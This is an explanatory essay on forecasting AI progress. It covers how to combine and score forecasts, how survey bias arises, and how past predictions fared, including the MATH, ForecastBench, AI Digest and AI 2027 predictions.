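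These framing effects make the dates themselves unreliable, but not necessarily the changes between surveys. Researchers clearly forecast earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022, since even the more cautious half of the 2023 sample expected to wait 34 years, less than the 37 years of the whole 2022 sample. Measuring such a change requires comparing answers to the same form of the same question. Comparing the 2022 date for occupations with the 2023 date for tasks would produce an apparent shift of 117 years.

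### Combining the answers

Suppose five people forecast whether a household robot will pass some test by 2029, and their answers are 1%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 90%. Here are three common ways to combine them:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Take the middle answer | 10% |
| Mean | Add the answers and divide by five | 29% |
| Mean of log-odds | Average the logarithms of the odds and convert back | 17% |

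Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Averaging the logarithms of the odds has the same effect as multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root. In this example the product is 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/9 × 2/3 × 9, or about 0.00035. Its fifth root is about 0.2, or odds of roughly 1 to 5, which is a probability of about 17%.

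If the most sceptical person changes her answer from 1% to 0.01%, the median stays at 10% and the mean at 29%, but the mean of log-odds drops from 17% to 7.5%. If she said 0%, the mean of log-odds couldn't be calculated, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The mean of log-odds is very sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.01%, which makes sense if she has good evidence for it but is a bad idea if she typed the first small number that came to mind. The median protects against careless answers but ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. The mean gives a lot of weight to the one person who said 90%.

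The best way to combine forecasts depends on how much care the forecasters have taken. The median is usually safer for a quick survey of strangers, while the mean of log-odds is better suited to practised forecasters who choose small probabilities deliberately. Organisers should pick a method before they see the answers, for the same reason that they should fix resolution criteria in advance.

The mean and median of forecast dates can differ by decades. Müller and Bostrom's survey defined high-level machine intelligence as doing most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year for a 50% chance of reaching it was 2040, and the mean was 2081. The earliest year respondents could choose was 2012 and the latest was 5000, so a few very late answers raised the mean by decades. Both figures leave out the seven respondents who said the chance would never reach 50%.

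### When opinion has two peaks

In a hypothetical survey of 101 experts, 51 expect a useful household robot in 2029 because they think current methods will soon be enough. The other 50 expect one in 2060 because they think it will take a new invention. The median forecast is 2029, but it becomes 2060 if one expert moves from the first group to the second. Journalists would report that experts had pushed their forecast back by 31 years, although 100 of the 101 hadn't changed their minds. The mean would barely move, but it would be about 2044, a year that none of the experts considers likely. Someone planning for household robots would do better to prepare for both 2029 and 2060 than for any year in between.

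Experts' answers often differ widely. On one LEAP question that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Quoting only the median hides a large group of researchers who think the risk is several times higher and another group who think it is practically zero.

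Quartiles show how widely experts disagree, but not whether they form two camps or one broad spread. Seeing that requires a chart of all the answers, ideally with the experts' written reasons. If those who forecast early dates expect robots to learn from video and those who forecast late dates don't, forecasters will learn more about the date from a good experiment on learning from video than from more averaging.

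### Who is invited and who replies

Müller and Bostrom invited four groups. Of the people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, 65% replied, compared with 10% of the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. The Oxford group therefore supplied 72 of the 170 responses. It was the group most committed to building general AI, and its members had attended an event organised by the people running the survey. Its median date was 2040, which was also the overall median, while the other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050.

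AI Impacts does more to avoid this. It writes to every author it can find at the chosen venues and describes the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress". In 2023 it first tried the survey on two small groups and offered $50 to only one of them. That group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered the money to everyone, which cost about $100,000. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the method, compares the resulting 15% response rate with the 4% of a larger recent survey of AI researchers. It also criticizes that survey for apparently excluding 20% of completed responses. AI Impacts later excluded 23% of responses to its own 2024 survey because it had invited those people by mistake.

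A common suspicion is that people worried about AI are more likely to reply. To test this, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for the risk of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the 5%, but it doesn't test for bias in the dates. A fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier year for high-level machine intelligence, because people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected it sooner and were less likely to reply. Checks like these can't show how the 85% who didn't reply would have answered, and in 2024 that share rose to 90%.

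AI Impacts finds people through papers published at selected venues, where the leading AI companies have been publishing less. Portfolio reports that researchers at those companies are therefore probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey. They may well hold different views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found the academics more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how large the difference is, but if it is typical, a survey with too few company researchers will give later dates than the field as a whole would. Those dates would not necessarily be less accurate, since company researchers have their own reasons to be optimistic.

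The problem is more basic for forecasts about robots. The 2023 survey included questions about when AI would be able to fold laundry, install the wiring in a house and beat people in a five-kilometre race as a two-legged robot. None of the six venues is a robotics conference. Some of their authors do work on robots, but many of the others have probably never had to repair or debug one. They may know a great deal about how fast neural networks improve but very little about what robot hands, motors and batteries can do.

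The survey counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get it done within a year if it chose to. That is a lower bar than requiring a demonstration, because nobody has to have done the task, and far lower than requiring a robot that people can buy. This definition makes the forecast hard to resolve, because the absence of a laundry-folding robot might only mean that no laboratory had tried to build one.

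AI Impacts asks respondents which area of AI they have worked in longest, so it could report the roboticists' answers separately. But each task got only about 250 estimates. If one respondent in twenty works on robots, only about a dozen specialists estimated when a machine will fold laundry. A better survey of robot forecasts would also invite authors from the main robotics conferences and ask both groups the same questions.

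## Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Suppose two people answer the household-robot question from the worked example above. Ines gives a 70% chance that a humanoid will pass the test and reach 10,000 homes before 2029, and Paul gives 20%. If no humanoid does, Paul's forecast was closer. A scoring rule expresses how close each forecast was as a number, so that anyone can compare Ines's and Paul's accuracy over many questions.

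### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, (f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the robot fails, Ines scores 0.7² = 0.49 and Paul 0.2² = 0.04. If it succeeds, Ines scores 0.3² = 0.09 and Paul 0.8² = 0.64. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Some authors add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every value, so scores from two sources can be compared directly only if both use the same formula.

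The logarithmic score uses only the probability, p, that the forecaster gave to what happened. Written as a penalty, it is −ln(p), so lower is again better.

| Forecast | Brier, robot fails | Brier, robot succeeds | Log penalty, robot fails | Log penalty, robot succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul, 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ines, 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
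| 99% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

The two scores differ most in how heavily they penalize people who were nearly certain and wrong. Moving from 99% to 99.9% on an event that doesn't happen raises the Brier score only from 0.98 to 0.998, but it raises the log penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. Someone who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite log penalty, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast afterward. The log score therefore makes sense when the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a thousand matters. The Brier score is better suited to busy panelists who give round numbers, because a wrong forecast of 100% scores only 1.

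### Why a proper score rewards honesty

Suppose Ines really believes 70%. If she says so, she expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 100%, she expects 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, and if she retreats to 50%, she gets 0.25. For any belief p and any stated forecast f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Once the forecaster has formed a belief, she can't change the first term. The second term is zero only if she reports that belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected result only by reporting her true belief. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper.

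Scoring forecasts by their plain distance from the outcome does not reward honesty. If Ines believes an event is 70% likely and says so, she expects an average distance of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but if she says 100%, she expects only 0.30. A contest scored this way would encourage forecasters to answer 0% or 100%.

In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced a "Brier Index", which is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, expressed as a percentage. They claimed that the index was strictly proper because the Brier score is. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out that on a single question the index depends only on the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which is not a strictly proper score. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had published the post, withdrew the claim. The fault matters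 little in practice for long records, because with ten independent questions the forecast with the best expected score is already very close to the honest one.

Gneiting and Raftery show that improper scores can favour forecasts that are far too confident. They took 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, made by running five versions of a weather model, and asked how wide the range around each forecast should be. The actual errors were about 1.5 times the spread of the five versions. Four proper scores favoured ranges based on 1.6 to 2.4 times that spread. Two improper scores, which look sensible because they reward putting a high probability on or near the right value, favoured 0.05 and 0.02 times the spread, so a forecaster who chose a method by them would have claimed near-certainty.

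### Scoring a numerical forecast

Many AI forecasts are numbers, such as a benchmark result at the end of the year. A forecaster can express her uncertainty by giving quantiles. Her 10% quantile is a value that she thinks the result has only a 10% chance of falling below. The quantile score, also known as the pinball score, penalises each one separately. For a quantile at level α with value r, and a result x, the penalty is

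- α(x − r) if the result is above the quantile;
- (1 − α)(r − x) if the result is below it.

Say Ines and Paul both expect a score of about 60 on some benchmark. Ines is unsure and gives quantiles of 45, 60 and 80. Paul is confident and gives 57, 60 and 63. The result is 72.

| Quantile | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 27 = 2.7 | 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 × 12 = 6.0 | 0.5 × 12 = 6.0 |
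| 90% | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Total | 9.5 | 15.6 |

Ines and Paul had the same median, so their scores differ only because of their ranges. Together, the penalties for the 10% and 90% quantiles equal a tenth of the range's width plus the full distance by which the result missed the range. Ines's wide range adds 3.5 to her penalty. Paul's narrow range adds only 0.6, but he gets another 9 because the result was nine points outside it. If the result had been 61, Paul would have won with a total penalty of 1.1 to Ines's 4.0.

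These penalties are in the units of the question, so a penalty in benchmark points can't be averaged with one in robot shipments until both are on a common scale. One way to do this is to divide each penalty by the penalty a simple standard forecast would have received.

### Calibration and small samples

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, researchers group her forecasts by stated probability and count how many events in each group happened.

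Good forecasts need to be informative as well as calibrated. If half of the events on a list happen, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the likely events from the unlikely ones. Her Brier score is 0.25. A calibrated forecaster who answers only 10% or 90% gets a better score of 0.09. Gneiting and Raftery recommend making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated.

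Most records are too short for the check to work. A perfectly calibrated person with ten forecasts at 70% will see five or fewer of the events happen about 15% of the time, and will look overconfident through bad luck. The Wilson interval shows how much a short record leaves open. For h hits in n forecasts, the 95% interval has its centre at (h + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) and extends on either side by

1.96/(n + 3.84) × √(h(n − h)/n + 0.96).

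If two of a forecaster's ten predictions come true, the 95% confidence interval for their true hit rate runs from about 6% to 51%. Measuring a rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 yes-or-no questions. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well language models predict real events, asks 500 questions in each fortnightly round. Even so, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, says that a reliable estimate of a model's accuracy requires around 50 days of predictions. Hardly anyone who forecasts AI has a personal record of that size.

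### The State of AI Report's record

The State of AI Report has now graded eight yearly batches of predictions:

| Year of forecast | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 |

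The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if partial hits get half credit. The 95% interval for the 48% figure is about 36% to 59%.

The forecasts made in 2025 are weak evidence that the forecasters have become worse at forecasting. Two of the ten were hits, compared with 31 of 59 before. If the true hit rate were still 53%, a batch would do this badly or worse only about 4% of the time, but this is the worst of eight batches, and the worst of eight is more likely to be this bad by chance. The number of misses didn't rise. Three forecasts that might have been hits in an average year were partials instead. With half credit for partials, the year scores 45%, down from 60%. The forecasters may simply have written more demanding predictions or graded them more strictly.

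The authors grade their own predictions but publish a reason for each verdict, so readers can check. Some of the hits in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, which lists all 69, look generous. In 2021 the authors predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They counted a model that reached 89.53% with about a fifth as many as a hit. In 2023 they predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits 2024. According to the published reason for that hit, one song had "already" done this and another had reached number 27 in Germany. According to a note on another hit, about a large AI company and a maker of AI chips, the following year's slides broadened the wording to "acquires or builds". This seems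 to conflict with the authors' promise never to edit a prediction after publication.

If a stricter judge counted these three hits as misses, the strict rate would fall from 48% to 43%. That change is smaller than the uncertainty from having only 69 forecasts. Working out what a good result would have been is a larger problem in interpreting this record than self-grading.

### Standards of comparison

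Nobody can now say how much skill the 48% success rate required, because nobody wrote down the odds of the predicted events at the time. The authors reasonably object to comparing it with a coin toss, since most of their predictions concern unusual events. If such events normally happen one time in ten, chance alone would have given about 7 hits, and the actual 33 is outstanding. If they normally happen six times in ten, chance would have given 41, and the authors did worse than chance.

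One minimum standard is the no-change forecast, which predicts that things will stay as they are. Predicting no change every time would have been right about 40 times out of 69, compared with the authors' 33. At least four of the authors' 33 hits were themselves predictions of little or no change: that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, that self-driving technology would stay largely in research and development, that no challenger would weaken Nvidia's position, and that global AI governance would make limited progress. A no-change forecaster would have got those four right, missed the other 29, and been right on nearly all of the remaining 36 forecasts.

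The report anticipates this comparison and says that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". That is a fair point, because someone who always bets on no change will miss every unusual event. In 2024, for example, the report predicted that an open-source rival would overtake OpenAI's o1 model on a range of reasoning benchmarks, and DeepSeek-R1 soon did. Probabilities would make the comparison fairer, because both sides would have to state how sure they were. A no-change forecaster who was certain each time would have a Brier score of about 0.42 (lower is better), and the report would have about 0.43 if it had given every prediction 90%. Giving every prediction 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten both. Even odds are therefore a sensible starting point for judging one of the report's open predictions, before adjusting for how unusual the event is.

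For anything that people measure regularly, extrapolating the trend is a harder standard to beat than predicting no change. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 40 last year and is 55 now. The no-change forecast for next year is 55, and the trend gives 70. If the result is 66, an expert who predicted 60 was off by 6 points, which is better than the no-change forecast (off by 11) but worse than the trend (off by 4).

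The scorer has to choose the trend before the result is known, because there is usually more than one candidate. If a system's time horizon has grown from one hour to two in six months, adding an hour every six months gives four hours a year from now, while doubling every six months gives eight. A scorer who chooses between these after seeing the result can make the same expert look good or bad.

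The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in its 2022 tournament did not beat either standard, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that never happened or quantities that continued on their trend.

A skill score expresses as one number how a forecaster compares with a standard. For the Brier score, it is 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ standard's score). A skill score of 100% means perfect foresight, 0% means the forecaster did as well as the standard, and a negative value means the forecaster did worse. Bastani and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters on ForecastBench. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25, so the superforecasters' skill score against that standard is 1 − 0.081/0.25, or 68%.

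Superforecasters' skill score drops sharply when the baseline is a market price instead of a constant 50% forecast. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms that already have a going price or community forecast. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) examined 57 such questions that had resolved since superforecasters answered them in July 2024. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083, and the market's was 0.100. This gave the superforecasters a skill score of 67% relative to always forecasting 50%, but only 17% relative to the market. The lower figure is more informative for someone who could have looked up the price for free. Of the 527 AI entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the price they had been given.

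Two people's raw scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions. A weather forecaster in a desert will have a better Brier score for rain than an equally skilled forecaster in Seattle. Similarly, someone who forecasts whether robots will do all housework by next spring will score better than someone who forecasts close elections.

The no-change forecast is also the right standard for "no earlier than" predictions. If a sceptic publishes twenty of them, all dated 2032 or later, and nothing has happened by 2030, she has a 100% record so far. The no-change forecast has the same record, so her skill score against it is zero. Her list deserves more credit if well-informed people were predicting the opposite at the time. The cleanest test is to score both sides on the same question, as with Paul and Ines, who score 0.04 and 0.49 respectively when the robot fails. It also helps if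 the sceptic says when she expects each thing to happen, because those dates can turn out to be too early or too late.

### How scoring misleads, and in which direction

Self-grading usually raises a score, because authors remember what they meant and give themselves the benefit of the doubt. But in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project rates one part of its own scenario as running behind schedule, mainly because it had since lowered its estimate of where things stood at the start.

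Counting related forecasts as independent doesn't bias the average, but it makes the record look more certain than it is. Ten forecasts about humanoid robots may all depend on whether somebody builds a durable hand. If forecasts come in batches of m, and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. The State of AI Report's batches average 8.6 forecasts. If we assume a modest correlation of 0.2 for illustration, its 69 forecasts would carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval for its strict success rate would widen from 36–59% to 30–66%.

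Scoring only the questions that have resolved so far favours forecasters who expect things to happen. Imagine 100 questions about whether various events will occur by the end of 2030, of which 30 eventually will. By the end of 2027, ten have occurred, and the others can't resolve as "no" until the end of 2030. On those ten questions, an enthusiast who said 90% to everything has a Brier score of 0.01, and a calibrated forecaster who said 30% to everything has 0.49. When all 100 have resolved, the enthusiast has 0.57 and the calibrated forecaster 0.21. Organisers can avoid this bias by scoring each question only after its deadline, even if the answer is known earlier.

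Early scoring can also make all forecasters look more accurate than they are. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that the benchmark's resolved questions lean towards the shortest time horizons, where the world has had little time to change. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the concern is fair for any young benchmark. Occasionally, early grading lowers a forecaster's score. The State of AI Report predicted that opposition to data centres would sway certain American elections in November 2026, and graded this prediction as a partial before anyone had voted.

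A score based only on famous predictions can be too high or too low, depending on who remembers them. Critics of AI collect the failures, and forecasters advertise their successes. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists eleven predictions, ten of them hits and one a partial hit. It prints the full record alongside, but people who share one good call on social media rarely do the same. Some forecasters will also have good records by luck. If 1,000 people each make five predictions by tossing a coin, about 31 of them will get all five right. Dominus found a real case of this on ForecastBench, where two entries beat the market price by more than the usual margin of error, but with so many entries, chance alone would have produced about two.

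Counting "late but right" forecasts as right raises scores and favours people who predict change too early. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. It graded this a miss, though the prediction came true later. Counting this and the 2018 prediction about the chip trade war as hits would raise the strict rate from 48% to 51%. Under such a rule the rate could only rise, because a miss could become a hit at any later date. The report rejects the rule on the ground that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". How late each event was is still worth recording, because a forecaster whose events regularly happen two years later than she predicted can be quite useful to readers who know to add two years.

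## How forecasts of AI in software turned out

In August 2021 the best AI system could solve 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of free-response questions from mathematics contests. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose research group had helped create it, paid for forecasts of how fast that figure would rise. He used Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate forecasts, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each of four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people took part. They predicted the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and for MATH their central forecast went from 12.7% in 2022 to 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought this was surprisingly fast, but the first results showed that it was far too slow:

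| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the range that the forecasters had given a 90% chance.

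The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of luck. Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The forecast for 2025 is a fairer test, because one announcement matters less over four years. Hypermind's forecasters had expected a score of 52%. In March 2025, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the site's users expected 97.2% that June.

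Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the second round in July 2022. A year later, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with everyone else's. The best scores by then were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both close to the middle of his range. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same date were slightly better than his. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, and the result was again far outside its forecasters' range. Metaculus users later became too optimistic about MATH. Their last forecast for June 2023 had a median of 76.3%, and the actual score was just below the middle half of their distribution.

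Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and said that a gain of 14 points was easy to imagine. The actual gain was about 18 points, and by his estimate most of it came from sources on his list, such as larger models and better step-by-step solutions. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some ways.

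In the first year, Steinhardt thought AI researchers underestimated progress even more than the paid forecasters did. In the second year, the researchers did better than the generalists. He suspects that effort explains much of the change, because his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the later forecasts were written probabilities with a little money at stake. Sarma and colleagues think that learning which kinds of forecaster do best is a key input for weighting longer-term forecasts. Steinhardt's ranking is weak evidence of who does best, because it rests on two benchmarks. One forecaster also skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did, and others with inside knowledge may have answered anyway.

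### The 2022 tournament

A much larger test began in the same summer. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the organisers graded them in Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. For four outcomes in AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

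| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 2.3% would have earned a Brier score of 0.95, and a forecast of 8.6% a score of 0.84. Good forecasters sometimes give low probabilities to things that then happen, but superforecasters gave these four outcomes an average probability of under 10%, and experts under 25%. The four surprises weren't independent, though, because they all depended on language models getting better at reading and reasoning. Anyone who underestimated that improvement would have missed all four.

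In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, when Minerva was just reaching 50%. Their forecast quickly failed. Steinhardt thinks some superforecasters may have run out of time to take Minerva into account, and that the experts may have done better just because they had heard about it.

Over all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants, which could easily be due to chance. This is partly because the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which helped them on AI but hurt them on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median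 forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts' better record on AI is therefore only weak evidence that they understood it better.

Individual forecasters did not beat the no-change forecast or the trend, but taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but not that it beat the trend. The participants were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average would have ranked around the third percentile in the tournament. The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserve more trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the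 38 questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100.

### Milestones in the researcher surveys

AI Impacts's surveys asked AI researchers about specific tasks as well as general machine intelligence. In the 2016 survey, the pooled forecast was that AI would first be able to write a good high-school essay in 2026. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also includes a high-school history essay among the milestones that experts expected to take years. ChatGPT was writing passable essays by the end of 2022, and teachers soon complained about it.

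Milestones that arrived late are much harder to identify than early ones, because the surveys cover only what is feasible, and a product may be missing just because no laboratory tried to make one. An early arrival is usually obvious from a product, so a list of resolved milestones will contain too many early ones. In 2023, researchers gave later dates for most of the repeated tasks, which suggests that some were running late. But some of those tasks are physical, so this is weaker evidence about AI in software.

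### What forecasters expected of 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several years of benchmark records fall early. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results:

| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
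|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
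| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right about the benchmarks. That verdict now looks a little generous, because Epoch later raised the OSWorld result, which left two of the five medians too low by more than 12 points. The forecasts were still a clear improvement on the 38-point miss on MATH in 2022.

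The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because the overall median mixed one group whose median was too low with another whose median was too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey and claimed a score of about 24%, when the previous record was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and around 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. As AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) points out, by the end of 2024 o3 had already passed the earlier group's forecast for the end of 2025.

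The Cybench forecasts missed partly because AI Digest told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Some respondents also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these might invite scrutiny, but the companies published them.

The forecasters overestimated performance on SWE-bench Verified by seven points. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, because it put the error rate at 5 to 10%. OpenAI's later audit suggests a higher rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI checked had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 138 were 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems were faulty. The faulty problems don't put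 a firm ceiling on scores, since models had seen some of the problems in training and could pass faulty tests anyway, but they may account for part of the forecasters' error.

Revenue was the largest miss, again partly because the baseline was outdated. The survey's $4.7 billion included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, whereas Epoch AI puts the companies' combined annualised revenue at about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. Many respondents seemed to expect revenue to double or triple each year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point. It actually grew about 4.8 times. Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue (December's revenue times twelve) with the total for the year, but among those who explained their answers, few clearly had.

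Respondents could also give 80% ranges. For RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained the outcome, so people were a little too cautious. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the outcome.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecast gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise to medium, a 65% chance that the level for model autonomy would rise to medium, and a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise to high. All three happened. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. After OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, AI Digest expected to declare the last of these questions ambiguous, but the final results count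 it as a yes. A fourth question, about persuasion, became void because OpenAI stopped tracking that risk.

These forecasters were not typical of AI researchers, let alone the public. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad. Despite expecting such rapid progress, they underestimated revenue by nearly half. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

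### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Several of the group's staff did well in the 2025 survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413 ranked forecasters, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. *AI 2027* covers the same period as the survey in more detail, and it can also be graded.

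AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by estimating a pace of progress for each measurable one. A pace of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and in the scenario, leading companies were worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after the scenario came out, so the pace was roughly a third.

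The group's headline figure, about 65%, depends on how one averages the paces of the individual predictions. Averaging all 15 equally gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The AI Futures Project considers computing power less informative than measures of what AI can do, so it combined the predictions within each category before combining the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. In a hypothetical case where seven compute predictions run at full pace and eight others, in four categories, run at half pace, the plain average is 73%, but the average of the five categories is 60%. Both methods are reasonable, so 65% is best read as the lower end of a range that reaches the mid-seventies or above.

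Mistakes in the original forecast can affect the result as much as the averaging does. The AI Futures Project published a graph of the 80% time horizon that contained an error. The actual time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the line on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the group's model with the same overall timeline. An outsider judging the group by what it published would use the first figure.

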